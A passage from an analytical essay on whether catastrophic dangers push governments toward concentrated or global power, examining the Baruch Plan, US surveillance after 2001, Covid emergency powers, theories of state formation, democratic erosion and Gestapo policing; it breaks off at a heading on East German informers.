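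The advisers wanted an international authority to own uranium plants rather than inspect national ones. Inspectors would have to work out which national plants were secretly supplying a weapons programme, whereas if only the authority could run plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its managers said it was for. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the advisers also thought that a body concerned only with enforcement would not know enough to recognise new threats. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which came out of this work in March 1946, would have centralised one industry without creating a world government, and it left as much research as possible to nations and private bodies.

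Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, took an altered version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). According to a cable from Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share its know-how with the authority once an adequate system of control was working, with punishments for anyone who broke its rules. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. *Time* reported that delegates privately called this clause "unrealistic".

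Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow.

Each plan left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and surrender its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have had the Americans give up their bombs before anybody could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The veto clause made Baruch's plan even less attractive to Moscow, because Western countries and their allies had a majority in the United Nations.

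It is less clear that a better plan would have succeeded. The original American scheme relied more on openness than on punishment, but it also depended on the two powers cooperating. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of documents on the Soviet response, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, had expected the US and British lead to last three or four years at most. The Soviet Union had its own bomb project and tested a bomb in August 1949, by which time the UN negotiations had reached a deadlock. People who want international control of AI still cite the Baruch Plan as a precedent.

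States built their own nuclear arsenals instead of adopting international ownership, and these arsenals concentrated a great deal of power inside states. The US Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave the federal government a monopoly on fissile material. It also made weapon design information secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen. The American president acquired sole authority to order a nuclear attack, perhaps the most extreme concentration of destructive power that any democracy has accepted. In 1954 Congress let private companies build and run reactors, and it later let them own nuclear fuel, but the secrecy rules and the president's sole authority remain.

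States gave much less power to international bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the Security Council, but it does not own the mines or plants and cannot punish anyone. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. The treaty lets five countries keep theirs in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Any member can leave with three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003.

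Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation for the small number of nuclear states, now nine. The world's stockpile has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 warheads to around 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts. But the same governments still control the weapons, and the last treaty limiting the two biggest arsenals expired in February 2026.

The nuclear case therefore supports the premise within states but counts against it between them. Governments chose to keep their own weapons even though they understood that a nuclear war could devastate civilisation, and some of the people who had built the bomb had told them that only an international authority could prevent one.

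### Terrorism after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. Later that year the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting telephone records in bulk. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency inside the executive branch, investigated the programme after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed it in 2013. Its chairman summarised the findings for Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014).

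For more than four years, the NSA collected the records on the president's authority alone, which he renewed every 30 to 45 days. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the programme in secret under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The judges heard only from the government and did not publish an opinion explaining their approval until August 2013, after the leak.

The NSA received almost every call record that certain phone companies generated. The records included the numbers, the date and the length of each call, but nothing that anybody said. The agency kept them for five years. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was connected to terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and one further step. If each phone had contact with 100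 others and none of the lists overlapped, a single search would reach

100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,100 numbers.

Real contact lists overlap, so the true figure would be smaller, but suspicion of one person could still bring in an enormous number of others. From 2012 the court let a computer system run the approved searches automatically and store the results. None of this needed AI, because phone companies already kept the records for billing and the rest was a large database.

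The Board concluded that the programme had shown only "minimal value". It found no threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The programme mostly duplicated work the FBI was already doing, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. The Board also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and recommended ending it.

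*Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze* points out that the Board split three to two on the key findings about the programme's value. A supporter could also say that such a programme is insurance, and that ruling out an American connection is useful when investigators have little time. The Board accepted that this had some value but doubted that it justified collecting everyone's records. It found no evidence that officials had deliberately misused the records. Its greater worry was that a later government might use them to harass or blackmail people, which is close to Bostrom's worry about turnkey totalitarianism.

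In 2015 Congress ended the bulk programme with the USA Freedom Act. Phone companies kept their own records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those connected with a particular suspect. This was a real restriction, but the NSA still collected more than 151 million records in 2016 and more than 534 million in 2017, according to the Cato Institute. Those totals include duplicates, so they overstate the number of different calls. After technical problems, the NSA deleted its records in 2018 and soon stopped using the replacement programme. The legal authority for it lapsed in March 2020. It took more than 18 years to end the whole arrangement, and Congress began only after a leak.

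Congress has found it harder to give up Section 702, which it added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the act's special court approves surveillance of foreigners abroad for up to a year at a time, without approving each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. They also collect messages between those targets and people in the United States, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

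The surveillance power in Section 702 grew over time. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, complaining that a temporary measure against terrorism spread to drug trafficking, cybersecurity and domestic surveillance. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it also let the government compel many more kinds of company to help, as Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, testified.

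But Congress had given Section 702 an expiry date. On 11 June 2026 the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, with Democrats objecting to the acting intelligence director, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The law lapsed the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected this to be the law's first meaningful lapse.

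The lapse has had little effect so far. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire. The court had approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two Senate committee chairmen have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

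By mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, argues that Section 702's supporters want to act before a new Democratic majority arrives and probably reforms it. The main dispute is whether the government needs a warrant to search Americans' messages. In 2025 a federal district court became the first to rule that it does, and that ruling is under appeal (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

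*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, by the FBI's count, these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The real fall may be smaller. Goitein warns that the FBI has failed to track all its searches, and the special court reportedly found in March that some search filters let analysts reach Americans' messages without the legally required approvals and records. Even so, because the power had an expiry date, its supporters had to win another vote, which supporters of the original phone-records programme never had to do in public.

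Much less power moved from states to international bodies. In September 2001 the UN Security Council ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. The order was unusually broad, but national police, courts and banks had to carry it out. The Council also kept a list of people whose assets all members had to freeze. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list, because he had not been given a fair chance to contest it. The Security Council then appointed an ombudsperson to hear appeals from people listed for links to Al-Qaeda.

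### Covid-19

During the pandemic, governments restricted the daily lives of far more people than they had after 2001. They closed borders, schools and businesses, and many ordered people to stay at home. Such measures could be an abuse of power, depending on how governments used them. International human-rights standards allow emergency restrictions that are necessary, proportionate, temporary and free of discrimination.

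The V-Dem Institute, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy around the world, counted violations of these standards, including emergency measures with no time limit, abusive enforcement, unjustified limits on parliaments and restrictions on reporting. Its *Democracy Report 2021* found major violations in nine democracies and moderate ones in another 23, compared with major or moderate violations in 55 autocracies. Most democracies therefore took extraordinary powers without seriously breaking the standards, and the worst offenders were often governments that already had few limits on their power.

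V-Dem's count covers 2020, so it doesn't show how many of the measures later lapsed. Most of the restrictions on daily life had ended by 2023. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, at the two-year limit set by the Act. France ended its special health regime that August. In Hungary, parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree from March 2020 with no fixed end date. The government gave up that power that June, declared another emergency in the autumn, and in 2022 cited the war in Ukraine instead of the pandemic as its justification.

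China is the best test of whether a state with few legal limits will give up such controls. Its authorities used phone apps with coloured health codes to decide who could travel or enter buildings. Within two and a half years, officials had also used the codes to control dissent. In June 2022, officials in Henan province turned red the codes of more than 1,300 people, many of whom wanted to protest because banks had frozen their savings. Yet in December 2022, after protests, heavy economic costs and the arrival of a variant that lockdowns could not contain, the government abandoned most of the system within weeks, though it kept the ability to build another.

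Governments gave the World Health Organization (WHO) very little new authority. Its members adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. The treaty commits them to prepare for pandemics and to cooperate on research, supplies and vaccine sharing. It expressly denies the WHO any power to change national laws or policies, or to require countries to ban travellers, order lockdowns or make vaccination compulsory. The United States, which had announced it was leaving the WHO, took no part in the final negotiations. Countries could not sign the treaty until they had agreed an annex on sharing samples of pathogens and the benefits of research on them.

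After a disease killed millions of people worldwide, governments were so worried about losing authority that they wrote a clause protecting it into the treaty. The vulnerable-world argument would require almost the opposite response.

### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

Temporarily centralising power under emergency rule is associated with democratic decline. In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

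That figure is relative to the usual risk. If a democracy had, say, a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, its chance under a state of emergency would be about 3.2 percent (2 × 1.59). Most emergencies would still end without erosion. The increase would matter more if a country spent decades under emergency rule, or if many governments declared emergencies at once.

In their revised paper, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney argue that emergency powers are an ideal tool for leaders who want to erode democracy while seeming to respect the constitution. They compare a state of emergency to a fever because it can be a symptom of a democracy already in trouble and may also make the trouble worse.

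It is difficult to tell how much of the 59 percent is due to declaring a state of emergency. Wars, coups and terrorist attacks can damage a democracy whether or not its government declares one, and leaders who already want more power may be quicker to do so. Turkey's government declared a state of emergency after the failed coup of 2016 and kept it for two years, during which voters narrowly approved a much more powerful presidency. But Turkish democracy had been weakening before the coup. Similarly, the Israel Democracy Institute dates Hungary's rapid democratic decline from 2010, a decade before the Covid-19 pandemic. A better test would compare countries that suffered similar shocks but had stricter or looser rules for declaring an emergency.

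Looking only at formal states of emergency can also miss some of the harm. France declared one after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ended it two years later, but first passed a law that made versions of several emergency powers permanent. A dataset that records only whether an emergency is in force would show this as a return to normal. It would also omit the American phone-records programme, which ran in secret under other legal authorities.

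### How far the cases apply to a worse danger

A defender of the premise can reply that none of these dangers was as severe, or as easy for an individual to cause, as a true Type 1 vulnerability. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths is about 80 times that number, and about 400,000 times the death toll of 11 September. A nuclear war could kill that many people, but so far only states have had nuclear weapons. Governments have therefore never had to decide what to do about a weapon that destructive which almost anyone could make.

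Inside states, this reply strengthens the premise. Almost 3,000 deaths led the United States to collect the phone records of people whom nobody suspected, so a government that had lost several cities would probably do much more. The main exception is a disaster so destructive that the state collapses and can no longer centralise power. The lapses after 2001 and 2020 also offer limited reassurance, because they came when the danger had receded or people had learned to live with it. A Type 1 technology would stay dangerous as long as people knew how to use it and had no defence.

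The reply is harder to apply above the level of the state. The Baruch Plan failed partly because governments wanted nuclear weapons for themselves. But no government wants its citizens to be able to destroy a city, so rivals might find it easier to agree to prevent this. There is some precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty together at the height of their rivalry, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but it left enforcement to the states and created no inspectorate.

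Biology is the more worrying precedent, since an engineered pathogen is the most plausible candidate for a Type 1 danger. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. When negotiators tried to add one in 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. In all three cases, governments acted mostly after the first catastrophe. A disaster might change their minds here too, but Bostrom's argument about timing implies that for some technologies, acting afterwards would be too late.

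The three cases also cannot show how often danger leads to centralisation, because all of them are famous for the strength of the response. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed more people than Covid-19, yet in the United States cities and states ordered most of the school and theatre closures, and the federal government gained little lasting power. The three cases do show that governments can greatly expand surveillance and emergency powers without creating anything like a world government. If a worse danger had the same effect, a totalitarian regime might emerge more easily in one country, but it would still have to defeat other well-armed states to dominate the world.

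## Other pressures toward larger and more concentrated power

Conquest, the oldest way of bringing many states under one government, predates nuclear weapons by thousands of years. Some other causes of centralisation also depend little on new inventions. Large countries can spread the cost of government over more taxpayers, and elected leaders can dismantle the limits on their own power. If these causes were strong enough, a totalitarian regime might come to rule much of the world even if nobody drew a black ball or built advanced AI.

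### How war builds states

The anthropologist Carneiro writes in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* that people lived in self-governing bands or villages for roughly their first two million years. Villages began to merge into larger units only around 5000 BC, and the merging then accelerated.

Carneiro explained the change by conquest. In Amazonia, a defeated village could move deeper into the forest. On the coast of Peru, people farmed narrow valleys between desert, mountains and sea, so the losers had to stay and pay tribute, and the winners became a ruling class. Over many generations, such wars turned villages into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into kingdoms. In a later restatement, *The Circumscription Theory*, Carneiro contrasted this with voluntary theories, in which villages give up their independence because they expect to be better off. He called the trend "irresistible" in the title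 of a lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*.

Other scholars are less sure. *Political Integration without Warfare* (2012) accepts that a government over several communities usually begins with conquest or the threat of it, but cites cross-cultural data against Carneiro's assumption that independent communities are normally at war. *Early State Formation* rejects his theory completely. The dispute is mostly about the first states, and nobody doubts that later ones grew by absorbing their neighbours.

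The sociologist Charles Tilly studied this process in Europe, most fully in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). By his count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. A king who wanted an army needed money, so he sent out officials to count people, survey land and collect taxes. He also disarmed nobles who might resist. Kings who were better at this defeated their neighbours, and the rulers who survived copied their methods.

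The officials and taxes added during a war often remained after it ended. In the United States, the number of people paying income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945. Employers began deducting the tax from wages in 1943, and they still do.

Tilly also thought that rulers' need for money gave their subjects some power over them. After 1689 the English king needed Parliament to pay for his wars with France, so Parliament met every year and gained control over spending. In Russia, which had fewer rich towns to bargain with, the tsars relied more on landlords and serfdom. War strengthened both states, but only England became freer. War didn't strengthen every state. The sociologist Miguel Centeno argued in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that Latin American governments paid for their nineteenth-century wars with foreign loans and customs duties, and came out of them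 with debts instead of strong administrations.

### Forecasts of a single world state

Carneiro estimated that the world had some 600,000 independent communities around 1000 BC, compared with fewer than 200 states today. If mergers kept reducing the number at the same average percentage rate, only one state would be left in about another 2,000 years, around AD 4000. In 1978, Carneiro projected a much earlier date of about 2300, which would require the merging to keep speeding up.

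A simple count treats Tuvalu and China as equals. The political scientist Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, avoided this problem by measuring the areas of states in historical atlases and calculating an "effective number" of them:

N = A² / (A₁² + A₂² + A₃² + …)

Here A is the world's total land area, excluding Antarctica, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the areas of the separate states. If four states hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the land, N is 10,000/3,332, or about 3, so the world is about as concentrated as if three equal states shared it. Small states barely affect N, which helps because little is known about most small states in the distant past.

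Taagepera found that over 5,000 years the effective number of states fell from close to a million to 24 when measured by area, and from about a thousand to 15 when measured by population. He fitted exponential curves to both series and extended them until they met at a single state around the year 4000.

In his model, the population figure should be roughly the square root of the area figure. This fits the start of the period, when the figures were a thousand and a million, but is a poor fit for the end, when the area figure was 24 and the population figure was 15 rather than about 5. People were therefore spread over many more states than the curve implied.

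Later work puts the date further in the future. In *How Top States Have Become Larger*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) projected when the largest state would cover the whole world. They got a date around 4400 by area and 5300 by population, or about 5000 when they combined the two. They stress that projections are not predictions, but they consider a world state highly unlikely much before 3000. Caplan's thousand-year period ends around then, and the century that 80,000 Hours considers ends long before.

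A sudden jump in size could bring the date forward. Taagepera found three such jumps, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. He and Nemčok connect the phases of growth with changes in the speed of messages. Messages now cross the world in a fraction of a second, so faster communication is unlikely to cause another jump.

Taagepera also measured how long large states stayed above half their peak size. The median was 130 years and didn't change over five millennia. States that expanded quickly also tended to shrink sooner. Rulers have therefore become much better at building large states but no better at preserving them. If that continued, ordinary growth might eventually produce a world state, but we would have no reason to expect it to last for millennia.

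### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks a world state will come much sooner. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003), he guesses it will take 100 to 200 years, although he says his argument doesn't depend on the date. He defines a world state as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence.

He begins with arms races. No authority above states protects them, so a state that fears its neighbours has to arm itself, and the neighbours arm in response. A better weapon may win a war, so states keep looking for one, and rivals have to copy whatever works. Over time weapons become more destructive, war costs more, and it makes sense to organise security on a larger scale. Nuclear missiles can now destroy even a large state within hours.

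Wendt doesn't think fear is enough to create a world state. States with nuclear weapons can deter each other, and many would prefer a tense stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. And although everyone might be safer under a common authority, no state wants to disarm before it is sure the others will.

Wendt therefore adds a second cause, which he takes from Hegel. People want safety, but they also want others to recognise them as having rights and standing of their own. They want this for themselves and their groups, and many will risk their lives for it. A master can make a slave show respect only through constant coercion, and he values little the respect of someone he despises. Wendt concludes that any order based on unequal recognition is unstable in the long run.

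He describes five stages, each a response to the problems of the one before:

1. *A system of states.* States accept no limits on what they may do to each other. Either the strong conquer the weak, or equals exhaust themselves and agree to recognise one another.
2. *A society of states.* States accept each other's right to exist, as European powers did in 1648, but still fight limited wars. As weapons improve, those wars become too costly, and citizens grow less willing to die in them.
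3. *World society.* States settle their disputes peacefully. Nobody has to help the victim, however, if one state breaks the rules.
4. *Collective security.* States defend one another. But each can still withdraw, rearm and decide for itself whom to kill.
5. *The world state.* States give a common authority the final say over organised violence.

States could skip stages or slip back for a time. The great powers have least to gain from the final step, and Wendt expects them to resist it. He thinks they will eventually give in because small states and terrorist groups will acquire more destructive weapons. So his argument does depend on dangerous inventions, but it requires only a gradual increase in the danger, not a black ball.

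In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), the political scientist Vaughn Shannon objected that a theory with a fixed end point denies people's ability to choose. If states make the rules of world politics, he argued, they can also decline to make a world government. Wendt replied that thinking about the end point makes people more aware of how their own actions help or hinder it, and that whole societies, like individuals, can decide their own fate. This reply defends the theory's value better than its claim that a world government is inevitable, because people who can decide their fate might decide to keep separate states.

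In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015), he still called a world state inevitable but conceded that the explanation needed a moral case for it. He also pointed to the growing unity of the European Union and to great powers' habit of seeking United Nations approval before using force. Since then, Britain has left the European Union, and Russia has invaded Ukraine without seeking United Nations approval.

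Wendt's world state would be quite limited. Countries could keep their own armies, cultures, economies and local politics, and it would not need a single leader. He thinks a despotic world state is possible but would not be stable, because the people it refused to recognise would try to break away. He argues that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the 1940s, their subjects would eventually have revolted, or the Axis would have had to accept them as equals.

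He admits, however, that unequal orders have survived for long periods because subjects were afraid, could not organise, or had learned to think they deserved no better. He sets no limit on how long such orders could last. An Axis empire that ruled for 500 years before falling would fit his theory and still count as stable totalitarianism.

### The economics of country size

In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore proposed a simpler explanation for the size of countries. A larger country can share the cost of an army, a tax office and a court system among more people, but it also contains more disagreement about what the government should do.

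In their model, the world's people are spread evenly along a line one unit long. A person's position on the line represents both where they live and what they want from government. Each country has its capital at its midpoint, and each government costs k, whatever the country's size. A person at distance d from the capital gets a benefit of g(1 − ad), where g is the value of a perfectly suited government and a is how quickly that value falls with distance.

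If N countries of equal size divide the line, the average person lives 1/(4N) from a capital. The total cost to the world is then

ga/(4N) + kN.

The first term is the cost of disagreement, which falls as countries become smaller. The second is the cost of running all the governments. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, so the efficient number of countries is

N* = √(ga/4k).

*For an example with invented numbers*, let k be 1 and ga be 40,000:

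| Number of countries | Cost of disagreement | Cost of governments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 |
| 50 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 200 | 50 | 200 | 250 |

The efficient number of states is 100, and a single world state is by far the worst choice in the table. If governments became four times as expensive, perhaps because each state needed a larger army, the efficient number would fall to 50.

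Voters would choose more countries than is efficient. People near a border pay the same taxes as people near the capital but get less for them, so they have a reason to break away even when this raises costs for everyone else. Alesina and Spolaore calculate that when majorities decide, the number of countries rises to √(ga/2k), or about 141 in the example.

If dictators keep whatever tax revenue is left after paying for the government, and need to satisfy only a fraction δ of their subjects, the number of countries is √(δga/2k). In the example, this gives 20 countries if they have to satisfy 2 percent of the population, but only one if they have to satisfy one person in 20,000, which would be 400,000 people in a world of eight billion.

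In the model, the less a dictator depends on the consent of his subjects, the more territory it is profitable for him to hold. But the model leaves out the cost of the garrisons and police needed to control dissatisfied subjects, and it does not explain how he would defeat his rivals. Its dictators are also not totalitarian, because they want only money.

### Why there are more states than in 1945

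The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and has 193 now. Some of the later members were already independent in 1945, but most were new states, formed when Britain, France and other powers gave up their colonies and when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke apart. The number of states has therefore risen over the past eighty years, contrary to Carneiro's trend.

Alesina and Spolaore's model can account for much of this. Democracies allow more secession than empires do. Trade matters too, because a small country surrounded by high tariffs has only its own market, whereas Singapore can sell to the whole world. As governments lowered trade barriers after 1945, independence became less of an economic disadvantage. If tariffs keep rising, size will become more valuable again.

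Wendt reads the same history as support for his theory. Colonial subjects fought for recognition and won it, and he thinks people will join a larger community only after others have recognised their own community. This might be right, but it makes his theory very hard to test, because both mergers and break-ups of states would count as progress toward a world state.

Conquest has also become rarer. According to 80,000 Hours, almost nobody has openly tried to take over a large expanse of territory for nearly 50 years, though it mentions Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a reason not to rely on this. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. Nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to attack the strongest states, and nationalism makes it expensive to occupy even weak ones. Fifty years is still less than half the 130 years that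 Taagepera's typical large state lasted.

No country is now rich enough to dominate the others easily. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output at market prices, and China about a sixth. Applying Taagepera's formula to countries' shares of output gives an effective number of nine or ten economies. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* argues that the old pattern of one leading power replacing another has "hit a wall", because no single state is large enough to take over from a declining United States. It also finds that the forces for a global state are currently weak. AI might concentrate wealth far more, but without AI a would-be conqueror would face several rivals with comparable resources. Even in the late 1940s, when the United States had by far the largest economy and was the only country with the atomic bomb, it didn't try to impose a world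 government.

### How elected leaders dismantle limits on their power

Although conquest has become rarer, many governments have been concentrating power at home. Most recent cases began with an election rather than a coup. The winner then weakened the institutions that could check him, often by legal means. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. It wrote a new constitution, enlarged the constitutional court, filled it with its own choices and redrew the electoral districts. Businessmen close to the party bought much of the press. Each step made the others harder for opponents to reverse, though none abolished democracy by itself.

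The widest survey of such changes comes from the V-Dem Institute, which asks thousands of scholars and other experts to rate countries on hundreds of aspects of democracy. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. They also counted countries that were becoming more autocratic:

| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 | 44 |
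| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |
| Share of people living in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share of people living in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |

Governments usually start with the press. Media censorship is the most common method, used in 32 of the 44 countries, and 30 are repressing civil society. Elections tend to deteriorate later. V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy. The measure of Congress's ability to restrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a century, while the measures of elections stayed stable.

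The totals depend heavily on a few large countries. India alone has about 18 percent of the world's people, so the share living in autocracies would fall from 74 to about 56 percent if V-Dem counted India as a democracy. The average country's score has fallen by only 10 percent since its peak in 2012, whereas the score weighted by population has fallen by 30 percent since 2003. Some countries are also close to the line between democracy and autocracy, so there might be as few as 84 autocracies or as many as 105.

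Expert ratings can also reflect the experts' mood. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline. Their data end before the sharpest recent changes, and a leader can do a lot of damage before voters can remove him. Still, their results are a reason to treat the size of the decline as uncertain.

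Democratic erosion can also be reversed. Poland's ruling party lost power in 2023 after eight years of weakening the courts, and Brazil's democracy has partly recovered since then. Nord and colleagues find that 70 percent of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed. But Venezuela, where voters elected Hugo Chávez in 1998, had one of the world's lowest democracy scores by 2025.

Erosion matters most when it happens in a very powerful country. 80,000 Hours suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future if a totalitarian regime takes over one great power and entrenches itself there. That would require neither conquest nor the world government that Caplan worries about.

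### Large states and totalitarian ones

Most of history's largest states interfered very little in their subjects' private lives. Around 1900, roughly a thousand senior officials of the Indian Civil Service governed some 300 million people for Britain. They depended on Indian clerks, soldiers, landlords and princes, and mostly wanted taxes and order. Such rule could be brutal, but the officials did not know what most villagers believed and had no plan to change it. The forces that merge states favour rulers who collect revenue and win wars, and a ruler can do both without an official ideology or a secret police in every town.

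Modern democratic erosion also usually stops short of totalitarian rule. Of the world's 92 autocracies, 57 still hold multiparty elections, though not free or fair ones. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, Staffan Lindberg, founder of the V-Dem Institute, observes that the present wave is slower and typically less violent than those of the twentieth century. A leader who controls the courts and television can often win elections without terrorising the population.

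More worryingly, the number of closed autocracies, which hold no meaningful elections for their rulers, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. Torture has also become substantially more common in 33 countries over the past decade. These governments have become more repressive, but most are still ordinary dictatorships.

Germany in 1933 is the clearest case of a democracy that became totalitarian. Hitler became chancellor legally, and within two months parliament had given his government the power to make laws without it. By July the Nazis were the only legal party. Unlike other leaders who have taken over a weakened democracy, the Nazis had an ideology meant to govern every part of life and several hundred thousand stormtroopers who were already used to beating up its enemies.

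## How totalitarian states controlled people without AI

The Nazis ruled with a small secret police. In 1937 the Gestapo had just over 7,000 employees for more than 60 million Germans, according to the historian Götz Aly, cited in *Coercion and Consent in Nazi Germany* (Evans, 2007). Half a century later, communist East Germany employed thirteen times as many secret police for about a quarter as many people. Both forces kept paper files, opened letters and tapped telephones, but they relied most on reports from other people. These two forces are the best evidence for the argument's fourth premise, that people and ordinary technology are enough to maintain totalitarian control.

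### Denunciation and the law in Nazi Germany

The historian Mallmann found in the archives that Prussia had one Gestapo officer for every 25,000 people in 1935 (*Social Penetration and Police Action*, 1997). Industrial Saxony had one for about every 10,500 people a year or two later. By January 1944 the force had grown to 31,374 officers, but they had to cover most of occupied Europe.

The Gestapo had too few officers to watch many people, so they mostly waited for the public to come to them. Mallmann brings together regional studies in which private denunciations led to 55 to 80 percent of the charges for offences such as insulting the regime, having forbidden relations with Jews or foreigners, and listening to foreign radio. No law required people to report these things. Most informants seem to have had private motives, such as a family quarrel or a business rivalry. A judge's wife in Frankfurt,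 jealous of her husband's friendship with two Jewish girls, asked the Gestapo to send them east. The Gestapo, which had not known about the girls, deported them on the next transport.

Neighbours could report a joke but seldom a conspiracy, because conspirators hid from them. The Gestapo infiltrated resistance groups by recruiting their members, often by offering arrested communists their freedom. The exiled leaders of the Social Democratic Party became so worried about informers that by June 1936 they had published 17 lists naming 405 members they suspected.

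Many of the public's tips were worthless. *Careless whispers*, an Irish Times article about Frank McDonough's history of the Gestapo, cites a sample from the Würzburg area in which three-quarters of the cases that began with a tip produced no conviction. In *The Gestapo*, a review of the same book, Gellately (2015) writes that Hitler himself complained about Germany becoming a land of denouncers. The regime still decided that too many tips were better than too few.

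Evans thinks that historians who call Nazi Germany a "self-policing" society badly understate the coercion, because they consider only the Gestapo and the concentration camps. By 1935 the camps held fewer than 4,000 of the people detained in 1933, but ordinary prisons held 23,000 political offenders. In 1937 the courts convicted 5,255 people of high treason. Milder threats reached many more Germans. Teachers and officials could lose their jobs, parents who opposed Nazi school policy could lose child support, and pupils who stayed out of the Hitler Youth could be refused a school-leaving certificate.

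*Denunziation im Dritten Reich* (2001) makes the related objection that many Gestapo cases were trivial and ended with a warning, and that the party's block wardens and local offices may have done more than the Gestapo to control daily life.

Both views can be right. A neighbour's letter denouncing someone is harmless unless somebody has the power to punish that person. A police force with that power, backed by courts and employers, can leave much of the watching to others.

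### East Germany's informers

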